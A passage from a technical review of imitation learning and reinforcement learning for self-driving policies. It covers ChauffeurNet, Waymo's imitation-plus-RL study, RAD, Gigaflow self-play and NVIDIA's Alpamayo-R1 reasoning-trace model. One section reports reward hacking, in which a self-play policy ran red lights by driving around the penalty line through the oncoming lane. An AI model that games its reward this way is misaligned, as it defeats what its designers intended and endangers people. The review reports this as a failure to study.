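| Bench2Drive (routes of about 150 m) | 83.6 | 84.9 | 97.0 | 96.8 |

The policy improved much more on the longer routes, where it meets more difficult situations and the penalties multiply. The two experts scored almost the same, so the gain did not come from the expert driving better. But the modified expert's greater caution might explain part of it, because wider margins also protect a policy from errors unrelated to hidden causes. The comparison cannot separate these effects because Nguyen and colleagues made all the changes together.

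They also tried giving the policy more information. In a later version with cameras on all sides, adding lidar raised the Longest6 score from 43 to 52 and the Bench2Drive score from 91.6 to 94.7. The best version, which also had radar, more training data and a better description of its route, scored 62 on Longest6. It completed 86.8% of Bench2Drive routes without a violation, compared with 96.6% for the LEAD expert.

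Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to well-known weaknesses of behaviour cloning, such as compounding errors. Unfamiliar places were a much bigger problem. On routes averaging 12 km in a town outside its training data, the policy scored 4.0 on a distance-adjusted version of the driving score, while PDM-Lite scored 58.5. Adding that town to the training data raised the policy's score to 14.7.

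An engineer can reprogram a simulated expert, but not a human driver, to ignore what the policy can't see. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work with human demonstrations. If a driver pulls over because of a siren, a recording without sound will show the car pulling over for no apparent reason.

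## Waymo's planners: adding synthetic mistakes and rewards to demonstrations

Causal graphs and diagrams help identify which inputs a policy should use. Researchers at Waymo tried showing the policy the consequences of driving badly, which doesn't require anyone to identify those inputs. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) added synthetic mistakes to recordings of good driving and penalised the policy for crashes. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) let a policy make its own mistakes in a simulator and combined imitation with reinforcement learning (RL).

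### A drawing of the street

ChauffeurNet trained on about 26 million examples, or roughly 60 days of continuous driving. Its input is a map seen from above, not camera images. The map covers 80 by 80 metres and reaches 64 metres ahead of the car. A separate perception system finds the other road users, and a program draws them on the map as rectangles. The map also shows the lanes, traffic lights, speed limits, the intended route and the car's own positions over the past eight seconds. The network outputs ten future positions, 0.2 seconds apart, and a controller converts this two-second path into steering and braking.

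The past positions can lead to the copycat problem. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a network that stops at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down, and so never stops when it drives by itself. They therefore erased the past positions from a random half of the training examples. Every version they tested included this step, so their results don't show how much it helped. When Wen and colleagues later tried a similar measure on NoCrash, it made almost no difference.

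### Mistakes that no driver made

Even with this simplified input, a car trained by imitation alone got stuck behind parked vehicles on narrow streets or hit them. Bansal and colleagues therefore altered some of the recorded paths. They moved the midpoint of a path by up to half a metre along each axis, turned the car by up to 60 degrees at that point, and fitted a smooth curve through the original start, the new midpoint and the original end. The second half of the curve shows how to recover. ALVINN's shifted images had the same purpose, but shifting them left smears, whereas a program can redraw a map cleanly from any position. Each altered example counted a tenth as much as a real one, so that the network would not learn to swerve.

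Some of the altered paths ran into other vehicles or over the kerb. Bansal and colleagues kept these and added a penalty for collisions:

L_collision = (1/WH) Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

B(x, y) is the network's estimate of the probability that its own car will cover a given pixel of the map at a given moment. Obj(x, y) is 1 if another road user is there at that moment and 0 otherwise, and WH is the number of pixels. If a parked van covers 100 pixels and the network gives each a probability of 0.5, the sum is 50. If the predicted path avoids the van, the sum is zero. A similar penalty applies to pixels off the road, and another penalizes departures from the shape of the target path, whatever the car's speed.

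The expert never hits anything in ordinary recordings, so once the network follows the expert closely, the collision penalty is nearly zero and provides little further training signal. The altered paths keep the penalty active throughout training, but it then conflicts with the imitation loss, which favours copying a path that leads into the van. In the final version, Bansal and colleagues switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples, so that only the penalties and a few related losses applied to those examples.

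### Parked cars, bends and slow traffic

Waymo's researchers compared five versions of the planner in simulation. All five could follow a lane and stop for signs and red lights. The researchers then tested them in 20 variations of each of three harder situations. In one, the car had to pass a parked vehicle, and in another, it started off course near a bend.

| Training | Hit the parked car | Recovered near the bend |
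|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | About half | None |
| With altered paths | About half | At least half |
| With altered paths and penalties | About half | At least half |
| Same, imitation loss at half weight | About half | All |
| Same, imitation loss off for half the examples | 10% | All |

Altered paths clearly helped the car to recover. Adding the penalties stopped it from hitting parked cars only when the researchers also switched off imitation in half the examples. Halving the weight of imitation in every example, which reduces its average influence by the same amount, did not have this effect. The remaining 10% is two drives out of 20, and in some variations the car approached too fast to get around the obstacle.

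In the third situation, a slow car was ahead, and some versions stopped and stayed there. In the two fastest variations, the final version tried to pass the slow car and clipped the left edge of the road, while the version with imitation at half weight did better. Bansal and colleagues also saw the final version become too aggressive in other new and rare situations. Less imitation helped the car get around obstacles but may also have removed some of the expert's caution.

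On 10,000 recorded examples, the version trained only by imitation had a lower path error than the final version, although it drove far worse.

### Taking away the stop sign

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the final version responded to the right causes. They ran 20 scenes with and without stop signs, and 20 with and without other vehicles. The car behaved correctly every time. In an example from Waymo's *Learning to Drive* (2018), the car stops fully at a stop sign, but not when the researchers delete the sign from the map.

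This test is an intervention, so it gives much better evidence about causes than low error on recordings does. However, stop signs and stationary cars are common in the training data, so the test does not cover rare causes. The researchers tested only the final version this way, so it is also unclear whether the synthetic mistakes were responsible for the result. ChauffeurNet later drove a minivan on Waymo's private test track, but Bansal and colleagues did not consider it fully competitive with other planning methods.

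### A reward for keeping a metre away

Waymo's 2018 account explains that the company avoided RL because it requires an accurate model of how other road users behave. Lu and colleagues used it anyway, with traffic that repeated its recorded movements. Their policy learns to maximise

E[Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_t)] + λ E[log π(a | s)]

The first part is the policy's expected total reward R in its own simulated driving, where s is the situation and a the action. The factor γ, which is less than 1, gives later rewards less weight. The second part is the behaviour cloning objective, calculated on the recordings and weighted by λ. Both parts guide the policy in situations that are common in the recordings, but the reward provides most of the guidance in situations that are almost absent from them.

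The reward consists of two penalties:

R = min(d − 1, 0) + clip(−1 − e, −2, 0)

Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and e is the distance to the edge of the road, negative while the car is on the road and positive once it has left. "Clip" keeps the second penalty between −2 and 0. A car that passes 0.4 metres from a parked van, well inside the road, gets −0.6. A car that drives half a metre inside the road's edge with nothing nearby gets −0.5. A car on the road that keeps at least a metre from the edge and from other vehicles gets 0, the maximum.

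A car that stands still in an empty lane also gets a reward of 0. The reward doesn't favor driving forward, so the car has to learn to do so by imitation.

Training with rewards in a simulator can also expose causal confusion. If the simulator included pedestrians, the policy that followed the brake light would hit them and be penalized each time, even if no engineer had noticed that it relied on the light. De Haan and colleagues used rewards to choose among policies they had already trained, whereas here the rewards change the policy itself. The policy learns what its own actions cause, which can be enough to drive well even if it has not learned why the expert acted.

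### The largest gain was in the hardest scenes

Lu and colleagues split more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco into ten-second segments. They trained a classifier to estimate how likely each segment was to end in a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove it again. They used this difficulty score as a stand-in for rarity.

The table shows the percentage of segments in which the car hit something or left the road. All the policies trained on the hardest 10% of segments. "Closed-loop imitation" is MGAIL, a variant of GAIL. Its policy drives in simulation during training and learns to behave like the expert.

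| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All segments | Distance covered, relative to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 97% |
| RL only | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71% |
| Imitation and RL | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 88% |

The combination failed 55% less often than behaviour cloning in the hardest 1% of segments, but only 23% less often overall. It failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation in the hardest segments and did slightly worse than it overall, although the overall difference is within the variation between training runs. The hardest test set had about 1,200 segments, so the combination failed in roughly 31 of them and closed-loop imitation in roughly 51.

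Another comparison is more relevant to rare events. When Lu and colleagues trained on only the hardest 1% of segments (40,000) instead of all 6.4 million, behaviour cloning's failure rate over all test segments rose from 4.35% to 6.85%. The combined method's rate rose only from 3.35% to 3.38%. A program can calculate the reward in any simulated scene, however few demonstrations there are. Still, scenes in the hardest 1% are far more common than the one-in-a-million events that Liu and Feng describe.

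Some of the gain may come from driving less, since the combined policy covered only 88% of the expert's distance. In a smaller experiment, a modest reward for progress increased the distance with little loss of safety.

### Traffic that does not react

Lu and colleagues also examined 40 of the combined policy's failures. In 15 of them, another road user hit the policy's car because that road user was following its recorded path and could not react, compared with 6 of 40 failures for closed-loop imitation. Such collisions make the policy look worse than it is and can also distort its training. If the policy brakes for a hazard that the expert ignored, the car behind drives into it, and the reward discourages braking.

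Simulators that learn from real traffic can have the same fault. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) tested TrafficBots V1.5, a model that normally controls every car in the scene. They made the ego vehicle follow its recorded path and let the model control the other cars. In about a quarter of 4,393 scenes, at least one of two realism scores dropped by more than 0.05, roughly the gap between this model and the best one on a public leaderboard. In one scene, the ego vehicle stopped as the light turned yellow and the car behind ran into it. Schofield and colleagues warn that a policy trained in such a simulator would have an incentive not to stop at junctions. They propose training the simulator with some cars following their recorded paths, so that it learns to cope with cars it doesn't control.

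### RL with camera images

Lu's policy received the positions of other road users from a perception system. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied a similar mixture to an end-to-end policy that drives from camera images. They first trained it on 2,000 hours of human driving. They then chose 4,305 clips of dense, risky traffic and turned each into a three-dimensional scene with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs and can show it from new viewpoints. They used 3,968 scenes for training and 337 for testing.

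The policy received a penalty and the drive ended if the car hit a moving road user or a fixed object, strayed too far from the expert's path, or pointed too far away from the expert's direction.

| Last stage of training | Collision rate | Average distance from expert's path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9% | 0.238 m |
| RL only | 14.3% | 0.345 m |
| Four RL steps per imitation step | 8.9% | 0.257 m |
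| Eight RL steps per imitation step | 12.5% | 0.323 m |

As in Lu's study, combining the two methods was safer than using either alone. Gao and colleagues attribute the gain partly to a better understanding of cause and effect. But when they removed the penalty for hitting moving road users and kept the other three, the collision rate was 23.8%, no better than with imitation alone. The policy may therefore have learned to avoid what the reward penalised, rather than learned cause and effect. Gao and colleagues did not test this by removing individual causes from a scene, as Bansal and colleagues had.

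The other cars in RAD also follow their recordings. RAD penalizes the policy for leaving the expert's path, so the policy can't learn a response very different from the expert's, such as a long detour around an accident. These penalties are hard to avoid because the images become unreliable in places the original cameras did not capture.

### Driving learned without a human driver

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) used no demonstrations. It trained a policy through *self-play*, in which the policy interacts with copies of itself. The simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 road users on a map. One network with six million parameters controls all of them, so each road user reacts to the others.

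Each road user is rewarded for reaching a destination, avoiding collisions and keeping to the lane, and penalized for running red lights or stop signs and for harsh movements. Each has its own random weights for these goals, which the others can't see. Some drive cautiously, some run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic, so a policy that has to drive among them can't assume that everyone will follow the rules.

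Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At less than $5 per million kilometres, this would cost under $8,000. If the simulator could produce an event that happened once per million kilometres, the event would occur about 1,600 times in training, compared with four times in the 100,000 hours of recordings considered earlier.

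Most simulated driving is also routine. Gigaflow estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than predicted, and discards the samples with the smallest differences, up to 80% of the total. This partly addresses Liu and Feng's curse of rarity, but some skills still took a long time to appear. One test used a situation that nobody had scripted for training, in which an obstruction closed all but one lane of a highway. The cars merged reliably only after about 90 million kilometres of training.

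The policy outperformed the best specialised systems on three benchmarks without training on any of them. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes based on Waymo's recordings. The researchers themselves judged that it could have avoided only five of these, and that it was at fault in those five. In Gigaflow, it drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. But all the other road users in that test were copies of the same policy, set to prioritise safety, so the figure is a poor guide to performance among careless human drivers. The policy also received the positions of nearby objects directly, with some noise, and has not driven a real car.

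Later work has started to extend this to end-to-end driving. In an example from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a car starts near the edge of the road. The policy trained by self-play slows down and steers back, while the same network trained by behaviour cloning drifts off the road.

Copies of the policy may not be essential to Gigaflow's success. *DriveZero* (2026) compares RL in which the policy controls only the ego vehicle with self-play, in which it also controls up to ten other vehicles. Self-play had no consistent advantage, even with twice as many training updates. Much of Gigaflow's success may therefore come from the amount and variety of simulated driving.

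### The policy does what the reward pays for

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu. On one set of CARLA routes, their two models had driving scores of about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow's policy. The models were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had much less simulated experience, but some of their failures came from the reward.

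The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, with a penalty for crossing it. The policy sometimes ran the red light without a penalty by moving into the oncoming lane and driving around the line. This is *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. It accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others happened because CARLA defines a violation differently.

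The reward also had no term for giving way at a stop line. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one behind a stop line on a side road. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. When the researchers hid the stop lines, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The policy had learned to avoid other cars but showed no sign of using the lines to decide which car should go first. The researchers could not easily add the missing term because they had not found a general way to detect automatically whether a car had given way.

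Recordings of human driving contain many conventions that are hard to write as rewards. *SPACeR* (2025) describes self-play policies' divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using them on real roads, because human drivers may be unable to predict them. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding some demonstrations back as a remedy. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that an imitation term ties the policy to the recorded behaviour and limits what it can discover. This limit matters most in rare scenarios, where the recordings provide the least guidance.

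### Events that the simulator lacks

More simulated driving produces new combinations of what the simulator contains. Gigaflow has cars, lorries, cyclists, pedestrians and obstacles, so it can produce a blocked highway or a driver on the wrong side of the road, but it has no ladders that slide off lorries. RAD's scenes come from recorded clips, so a ladder could appear only if a car had already recorded one, and Lu's training has the same limit.

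Generated scenes could relax this constraint. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. The simulator produces both camera images and lidar data, and engineers can request a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, and a vehicle carrying precariously placed furniture, which is close to the ladder case. The company says the model can generate situations its fleet has never observed and stays realistic on routes where reconstructed scenes do not.

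Waymo gives no figures for how much this improves its cars' driving. An engineer still has to think of the event, and the simulated furniture has to fall roughly as it would on a real road, or the policy will learn to dodge the wrong thing.

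## Alpamayo-R1: training a model to state causes before it acts

A simulator prepares a policy only for events that somebody has recorded or thought to request. *Alpamayo-R1*, an October 2025 paper by NVIDIA researchers (revised in January 2026), proposes another way to prepare for unfamiliar events. Its model, also called Alpamayo-R1, is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which takes images and text and produces text and driving actions. Before it plans a path, the model generates a *reasoning trace*, a few sentences about what the car should do and why. The researchers hoped that training the model to connect decisions with their causes would help it cope better when those causes appear in an unfamiliar scene.

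The Alpamayo-R1 paper attributes imitation learning's failures in rare, dangerous scenarios to scarce examples and a limited understanding of causes. Each problem makes the other worse. Suppose a driver brakes as a ball rolls into the road, beside a parked van, in light rain, just after a speed limit sign. The ball, the van, the rain or the sign could each explain the braking. Thousands of similar recordings would include vans without balls and balls without rain, which would rule out the wrong explanations, but an event this rare may appear only three or four times. A sentence that names the ball as the cause rules out the other explanations at once, if it is correct.

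### Three faults in earlier explanations

Other researchers had already collected written explanations of driving, first a small set written by people and then many more written by language models. *Alpamayo-R1* finds three faults in these explanations.

Some explanations are vague about what the car should do. One describes a person pushing a trolley towards the car and ends with advice to be cautious. A cautious driver might brake, move over or carry on slowly, so the advice hardly narrows down the car's path.

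Others give superficial reasons, such as sunny weather, a wide road or "traffic rules". These may be true, but they would still be true if the driver had done something else.

The third fault is that some explanations cite events that happened after the car acted, because the labeller had watched the whole clip. Suppose a car slows at second 2 because the van ahead brakes, and a child runs into the road at second 4. A labeller who has seen both may write that the car slowed for the child. In training, the model sees only the images up to second 2, so it can reproduce this explanation only by mentioning a child who is not in them. NVIDIA calls this fault causal confusion, although it differs from the brake-light problem. It is closer to the mismatch Nguyen and colleagues found with experts that see through parked vans, except that here the labeller's extra information is about later events.

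### One decision and its causes

NVIDIA designed the *Chain of Causation* format to avoid these faults. Each entry contains a driving decision, the "critical components" that caused it, and a short trace linking them.

An annotator picks the decision from a closed list of 15. Seven concern speed, such as following the car in front, yielding or stopping at a red light, and eight concern steering, such as changing lanes, turning or moving over within the lane. The annotator can pick at most one of each kind. The definitions separate manoeuvres that look alike. For example, a car that slows behind another in the same stream of traffic is following it, while a car that slows to let someone cross is yielding. Each decision corresponds to a recognisable kind of path, so the list doesn't include "be cautious".

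Annotators can choose causes from suggested categories, such as road users, traffic lights, stop signs, speed bumps, lane markings, the planned route and bad weather, or add their own. They record only causes that directly influenced the decision. Combining an open list of causes with a limited set of decisions suits rare scenarios, because a car can respond to a fallen ladder in only a few ways, but nobody could list in advance every object that might fall onto the road.

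Annotators also need to know which moment to explain. A rule-based program finds 20-second clips of 16 kinds of situation and balances the number of clips of each kind. In 11 of these kinds, the car reacts to something, such as a pedestrian or a vehicle cutting in. The moment to explain, called the *keyframe*, is usually about 0.5 seconds before the car starts to brake or move aside. The causes must be visible in the two seconds before the keyframe, and the decision describes what the car does in the six seconds after it. In the other five kinds, such as waiting for a gap before changing lanes, the keyframe can fall anywhere within a longer period.

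For traffic lights, a special rule sets the keyframe at either 0.5 seconds before the car brakes or the moment the light turns yellow or red, whichever comes later. If the driver was already slowing when the light changed, the keyframe is the moment of the change, because the light could not have been a reason to stop before then.

This timing may also reduce the copycat problem. Half a second before the car reacts, its recent motion does not yet show what it will do, so a policy that continues that motion will get the path wrong. For much the same reason, Wen and colleagues gave extra weight to frames in which the expert's action changed.

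The two-second window excludes earlier causes, such as a warning sign the driver passed five seconds before. The public version of the model receives only 0.4 seconds of video, as four frames from each of four cameras, according to its model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025). If a child was visible 1.5 seconds before the keyframe and then disappeared behind a van, a correct label could mention the child, but the model would have no image of the child.

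### An all-way stop as a labelled example

*Alpamayo-R1* includes a trace for a junction where every driver must stop and then take turns. Under the labelling rules, the full entry would look roughly like this, with the trace slightly reworded:

- **Speed decision:** stop for a fixed constraint (the stop sign)
- **Steering decision:** none
- **Critical components:** an all-way stop sign; a black SUV coming from the left and going straight on; a white car coming from the right and going straight on
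- **Trace:** The ego vehicle is slowing down and waiting at the sign because this is an all-way stop. The black SUV and the white car are both driving straight across. The ego vehicle will probably go once it has yielded to them.

The entry leaves out the weather and the width of the road. The closed list can also force a choice between decisions. This driver both stops for a sign and yields to other drivers, which the list counts as separate decisions, and the rule is to record whichever comes first after the keyframe.

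Many traces are shorter. In an example NVIDIA gives of the public model's output, the car should nudge left to "increase clearance from the construction cones" in its lane.

### Human labellers, GPT-5 and quality checks

Human annotators first list possible causes from the two seconds before the keyframe, using a tool that separates this part of the clip from what follows. They then look at all eight seconds and reject the clip if the driver did something illegal or unsafe. Otherwise, they choose the decision and write the trace, which may mention only the listed causes, the route and traffic rules.

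A second annotator checks every entry, and experienced auditors recheck 10% to 20%. They look for circular reasoning, wrongly attributed causes and missing conditions. Every decision must have at least one listed cause or be marked "unobserved" with a short justification. Annotators should also prefer the immediate cause. If the car is third in a queue at a red light, for example, the immediate cause is the stopped car in front.

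NVIDIA used vision-language models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 to produce labels in large numbers. A program first converts the car's path into simple movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", ten times per second, and places a keyframe where the movement changes. GPT-5 receives two video frames per second along with the car's path, speed and movements. NVIDIA instructs it to find causes in the two seconds before the keyframe and to use the six seconds after it to identify the decision. GPT-5 then ranks the causes and keeps only those that directly influenced the decision.

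The resulting dataset has 700,000 video segments. NVIDIA's researchers considered it essential that people verify about 10% of the labels for further training and evaluation. But they left additional rounds of training on human-written traces for later, and argued that imperfect automatic labels were already useful.

NVIDIA has since expanded the automatic labelling. Its *LLM Info* (2026) reports about 3.7 million traces for a larger successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, and describes a public labelling program that needs no human annotation. It also reports 3 million traces for the first model, whose own model card lists 700,000. NVIDIA has published 2,077 human-verified labels.

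The researchers also used GPT-5 to grade the traces. They chose 2,000 examples and graded them with true-or-false questions about the decision, the presence of causes and whether those causes explained the decision. GPT-5 agreed with human evaluators 92% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often "true" was the right answer. If "true" was right for 90% of the questions, a grader that always answered "true" would reach 90% agreement. GPT-5 may also miss errors when grading that it makes when labelling.

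By this method, the structured traces scored 132.8% higher on causal relationships than the free-form ones. No trace can score above 100%, so the free-form traces must have scored below 43%. Part of the score depends on whether a trace contains a clear decision and its causes, which only the new format requires. The gain is therefore good evidence that the format removed vague explanations, but weaker evidence that the stated causes are the true ones.

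### From images to acceleration and curvature

Alpamayo-R1 builds on Cosmos-Reason, NVIDIA's vision-language model for robots and vehicles. NVIDIA had already trained Cosmos-Reason on 3.7 million questions about images and videos to teach it physical common sense. About 24,700 of those questions were about driving videos. NVIDIA then added 100,000 driving examples that identify the important objects and explain the next action.

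Like other language models, Cosmos-Reason works with *tokens*, small units that can stand for part of a word or part of an image. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. Alpamayo-R1 arranges everything in one sequence:

[images, recent motion, reasons, path]

Each part can depend on everything before it. If o stands for the images and recent motion, and c for the controls that produce the path, the probability of a complete output is

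π(reasons, c | o) = π(reasons | o) × π(c | o, reasons)

The second factor allows the reasons to influence the path. However, it also contains o, so even though the reasons come first in the sequence, the model can ignore them and plan directly from the images and the car's recent motion.

The controls c consist of 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for every tenth of a second. Each pair gives an acceleration a and a curvature κ, which says how sharply the car turns. NVIDIA's researchers had first trained the model on positions, but sensor noise in the recordings interfered with learning. They therefore let the model choose the controls and calculate the positions from them. If the car has speed v, heading θ and position (x, y), its values after a step of Δt = 0.1 seconds are

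v′ = v + a·Δt

θ′ = θ + κ·v·Δt + ½·κ·a·Δt²

x′ = x + ½·(v·cos θ + v′·cos θ′)·Δt

y′ = y + ½·(v·sin θ + v′·sin θ′)·Δt

The car cannot jump sideways, whatever controls the model chooses. For example, if it is travelling at 10 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared on a curve with a radius of 100 metres (κ = 0.01), then after a tenth of a second it has slowed to 9.8 metres per second, turned about 0.57 degrees and moved about 0.99 metres.

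A smaller network, the *action expert*, generates these controls by *flow matching*, a method that gradually turns random numbers into a plausible output. During training, a program mixes the human driver's controls c with random noise ε:

c_t = t·c + (1 − t)·ε

The mixture ranges from pure noise at t = 0 to the driver's controls at t = 1. The action expert receives the mixture along with Cosmos-Reason's internal representation of the images, recent motion and reasons. It learns to predict c − ε, the direction from the noise to the driver's controls.

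Suppose the driver's value for a single acceleration is −2 and the noise is 1. Halfway between them, the mixture is −0.5, and the correct direction is −3. When the model drives, it starts from noise and by default takes ten steps, each a tenth of the predicted direction. If its predictions are right, ten steps of −0.3 take it from 1 to −2. Different noise can lead to different paths, so the action expert can propose both waiting behind a parked van and pulling out around it, instead of an average of the two.

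The method is also fast, taking 99 milliseconds per plan in NVIDIA's test on one of its graphics processors. Writing a 40-token trace took 70 of these milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about a metre. Generating the path took about 9 milliseconds, using five steps instead of ten, but would have taken 222 milliseconds token by token.

### Copying the reasons

Training has three stages. In the first, Cosmos-Reason learns to output actions. A program rounds each acceleration and curvature to one of a fixed set of values and assigns a token to each value, so a path becomes 128 tokens. Cosmos-Reason learns to predict these tokens as it predicts words. The action expert learns to produce the same paths by flow matching, but its errors aren't used to update Cosmos-Reason's weights.

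NVIDIA uses the action tokens only for training. They let the model learn reasons and actions in one sequence, and they give each action a probability that RL can adjust. The car follows the action expert's path, so whatever the model learns through the tokens has to carry over to the action expert.

The second stage is *supervised fine-tuning* on Chain of Causation. Training maximises the average, over all labelled examples, of

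log π(reasons, c | o) = log π(reasons | o) + log π(c | o, reasons)

The last term is ordinary behaviour cloning with the reasons as an extra input. The term before it is also behaviour cloning, but the expert is whoever wrote the trace, either an annotator or GPT-5. The model learns which words such a writer would produce for a given scene. The reasons are demonstrations, just like the steering, so copying them can fail in the same ways.

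A model trained to state causes can still suffer from causal confusion. Suppose the dataset contains 1,000 stops at pedestrian crossings, and the cause given in the trace is a pedestrian in 980 of them and something else, such as a dog or a fallen branch, in the other 20. A model that writes "pedestrian" whenever it sees a crossing will be right 98% of the time without looking for pedestrians, but it will also write "pedestrian" when the reason for stopping is a branch.

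Errors can compound within the text too. During fine-tuning, the model predicts each word from the correct words before it. When it drives, it continues from its own words, so a trace that begins by naming the wrong object may go on to justify the wrong decision.

As in the example of the child and the plastic bag, the training objective doesn't distinguish important errors from trivial ones. Writing "cyclist" instead of "pedestrian" can increase the loss by the same amount as writing "grey" instead of "black".

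*Alpamayo-R1* itself lists four limits of copying traces:

- The automatic labels contain errors, which the model may learn.
- The model may memorise common patterns of reasoning that do not carry over to new scenarios.
- Nothing in the objective makes the model check its words against the images, so it may invent causes.
- The path may contradict the reasons.

In one of the paper's examples, the fine-tuned model overlooks construction barriers and describes an ordinary drive behind a red car. In another, the trace has the car accelerate after stopping, but the planned path stops halfway and never resumes, much like the inertia failures of CILRS.

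### Rewards for reasons, consistency and paths

The third stage uses RL to address these limits. The model produces several traces and paths for the same recorded scene, and a program gives each attempt a reward. NVIDIA adopted *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a method that compares each attempt with the others in its group. If attempt i has reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = r_i − average reward of the group

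Each attempt then receives a weight,

w_i = exp(β·A_i) / Σ exp(β·A_j)

and training maximises the expected value of

w_i · (log π(attempt i) − λ·KL)

The number β controls how strongly training favours the best attempts. KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned one, and λ sets how strongly training penalises that movement. The penalty keeps the model from exploiting errors in the rewards, but it also keeps the model close to the traces it learned to copy.

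Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 5, 3, 3 and 1, and β is 1. Their advantages are 2, 0, 0 and −2. The best attempt receives about 78% of the weight and the worst about 1%. If all four had earned 5, their weights would be equal and the model would not learn to prefer any of them.

The reward has three parts. One is a score for the quality of the reasons, given by a large reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 or Cosmos-Reason. This critic receives the generated trace, the dataset's trace and the camera images from the last moment before the decision, and gives a score from 0 to 5. A 5 means that the behaviour and causes fully match the dataset's trace, and a 0 means that the two traces are unrelated or opposite. NVIDIA's researchers argue that such models are better at judging driving explanations than at writing them.

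This comparison is more sensible than matching individual words, because a critic can accept a correct explanation in different words. But the critic still grades against the dataset's trace, so if the trace wrongly gives the rain as the cause and the model correctly gives the ball, the model may lose points. Images from a single moment also make it hard to tell whether another car is moving or has stopped.

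To score consistency, a program extracts the intended behaviour from the trace and converts the planned path into simple movements. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering. It is 0 if they don't match, for example when the intended behaviour is to accelerate but the planned path is stationary, or if the program can't find a recognised decision in the trace. The program doesn't check the stated cause, so "brake for the ball" and "brake for the rain" both get a 1 if the planned path includes braking.

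The path reward consists of three penalties, which can be written as

r_path = −(λ₁·‖x − x_expert‖² + λ₂·[collision] + λ₃·jerk)

Here x is the planned path, x_expert is the human driver's path, [collision] is 1 if the plan hits something and 0 otherwise, and jerk measures how abruptly the acceleration changes. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set how much each penalty counts.

Two important parts of the reward still depend on demonstrations, because the critic compares the model's reasons with a written trace and the path reward measures distance from a human path. The consistency, collision and jerk terms do not need a demonstration. Lu and colleagues went further with RL by having their policy drive in a simulator, where its actions changed what happened next. Alpamayo-R1's rewards apply to plans for recorded scenes, so the model does not learn what situations would follow from a bad plan.

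RL takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate and grade many attempts, so NVIDIA's researchers used only part of the data. They selected scenes in which the model's probabilities didn't match the rewards, for example because it gave the worst of four attempts the highest probability, and added a similar number of random scenes. This concentrates training on scenes where the model ranks attempts wrongly, although the method can select a rare event only if the recordings contain one.

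In December 2025, NVIDIA released the weights of a version with about 10 billion parameters, and later renamed it Alpamayo 1. This version had gone through only the supervised stages of this training, according to its code page, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1*. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) announced Alpamayo 1.5, which did receive RL. NVIDIA has since added AlpaGym, a system in which version 1.5 can train on the consequences of its driving among simulated cars that react to it.

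### In what sense are the reasons causal?

A Chain of Causation label records a judgement about why a driver acted. An annotator or GPT-5 is given the car's next action and searches the preceding two seconds for an explanation. The driver may have acted for another reason, such as a siren, which the video doesn't capture. A careful annotator can mark the cause as unobserved rather than invent one, but the model still doesn't receive the sound.

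Such judgements can still add information that the recordings lack. An annotator knows that drivers stop for the red light and not for the walk sign that always accompanies it. Kumor and colleagues left the imitator to supply this kind of causal structure. Chain of Causation supplies a small part of it for each scene, such as an arrow from the red light to the decision to stop.

Restricting causes to the past prevents annotators from attributing a decision to something that happened after it. But not every earlier event is a cause. The rain and the ball both came before the driver braked, so to choose between them, the annotator has to imagine how the driver would have behaved without each one.

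Under the rule about immediate causes, a label can be far from the answer to that question. For the third car in a queue at a red light, the label names the stopped car in front. Without that car, the driver would have moved up a few metres and stopped anyway, but if the light had been green, the queue would have been moving. The label reasonably describes what the driver was reacting to, but a model that learns it may connect stopping with queues more strongly than with lights. Samsami and colleagues' model relied on the car in front in a similar way.

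None of the labels comes from an intervention. The dataset does not pair a scene containing a ball with the same scene without it, so fine-tuning teaches the model which explanations go with which scenes. In Pearl's terms, this is association, even if the explanations use the word "because". Bansal and colleagues got stronger evidence by deleting stop signs from ChauffeurNet's map and checking whether the car still stopped. A comparable test of Alpamayo-R1 would need to check both the reasoning trace and the planned path, since either could change without the other.

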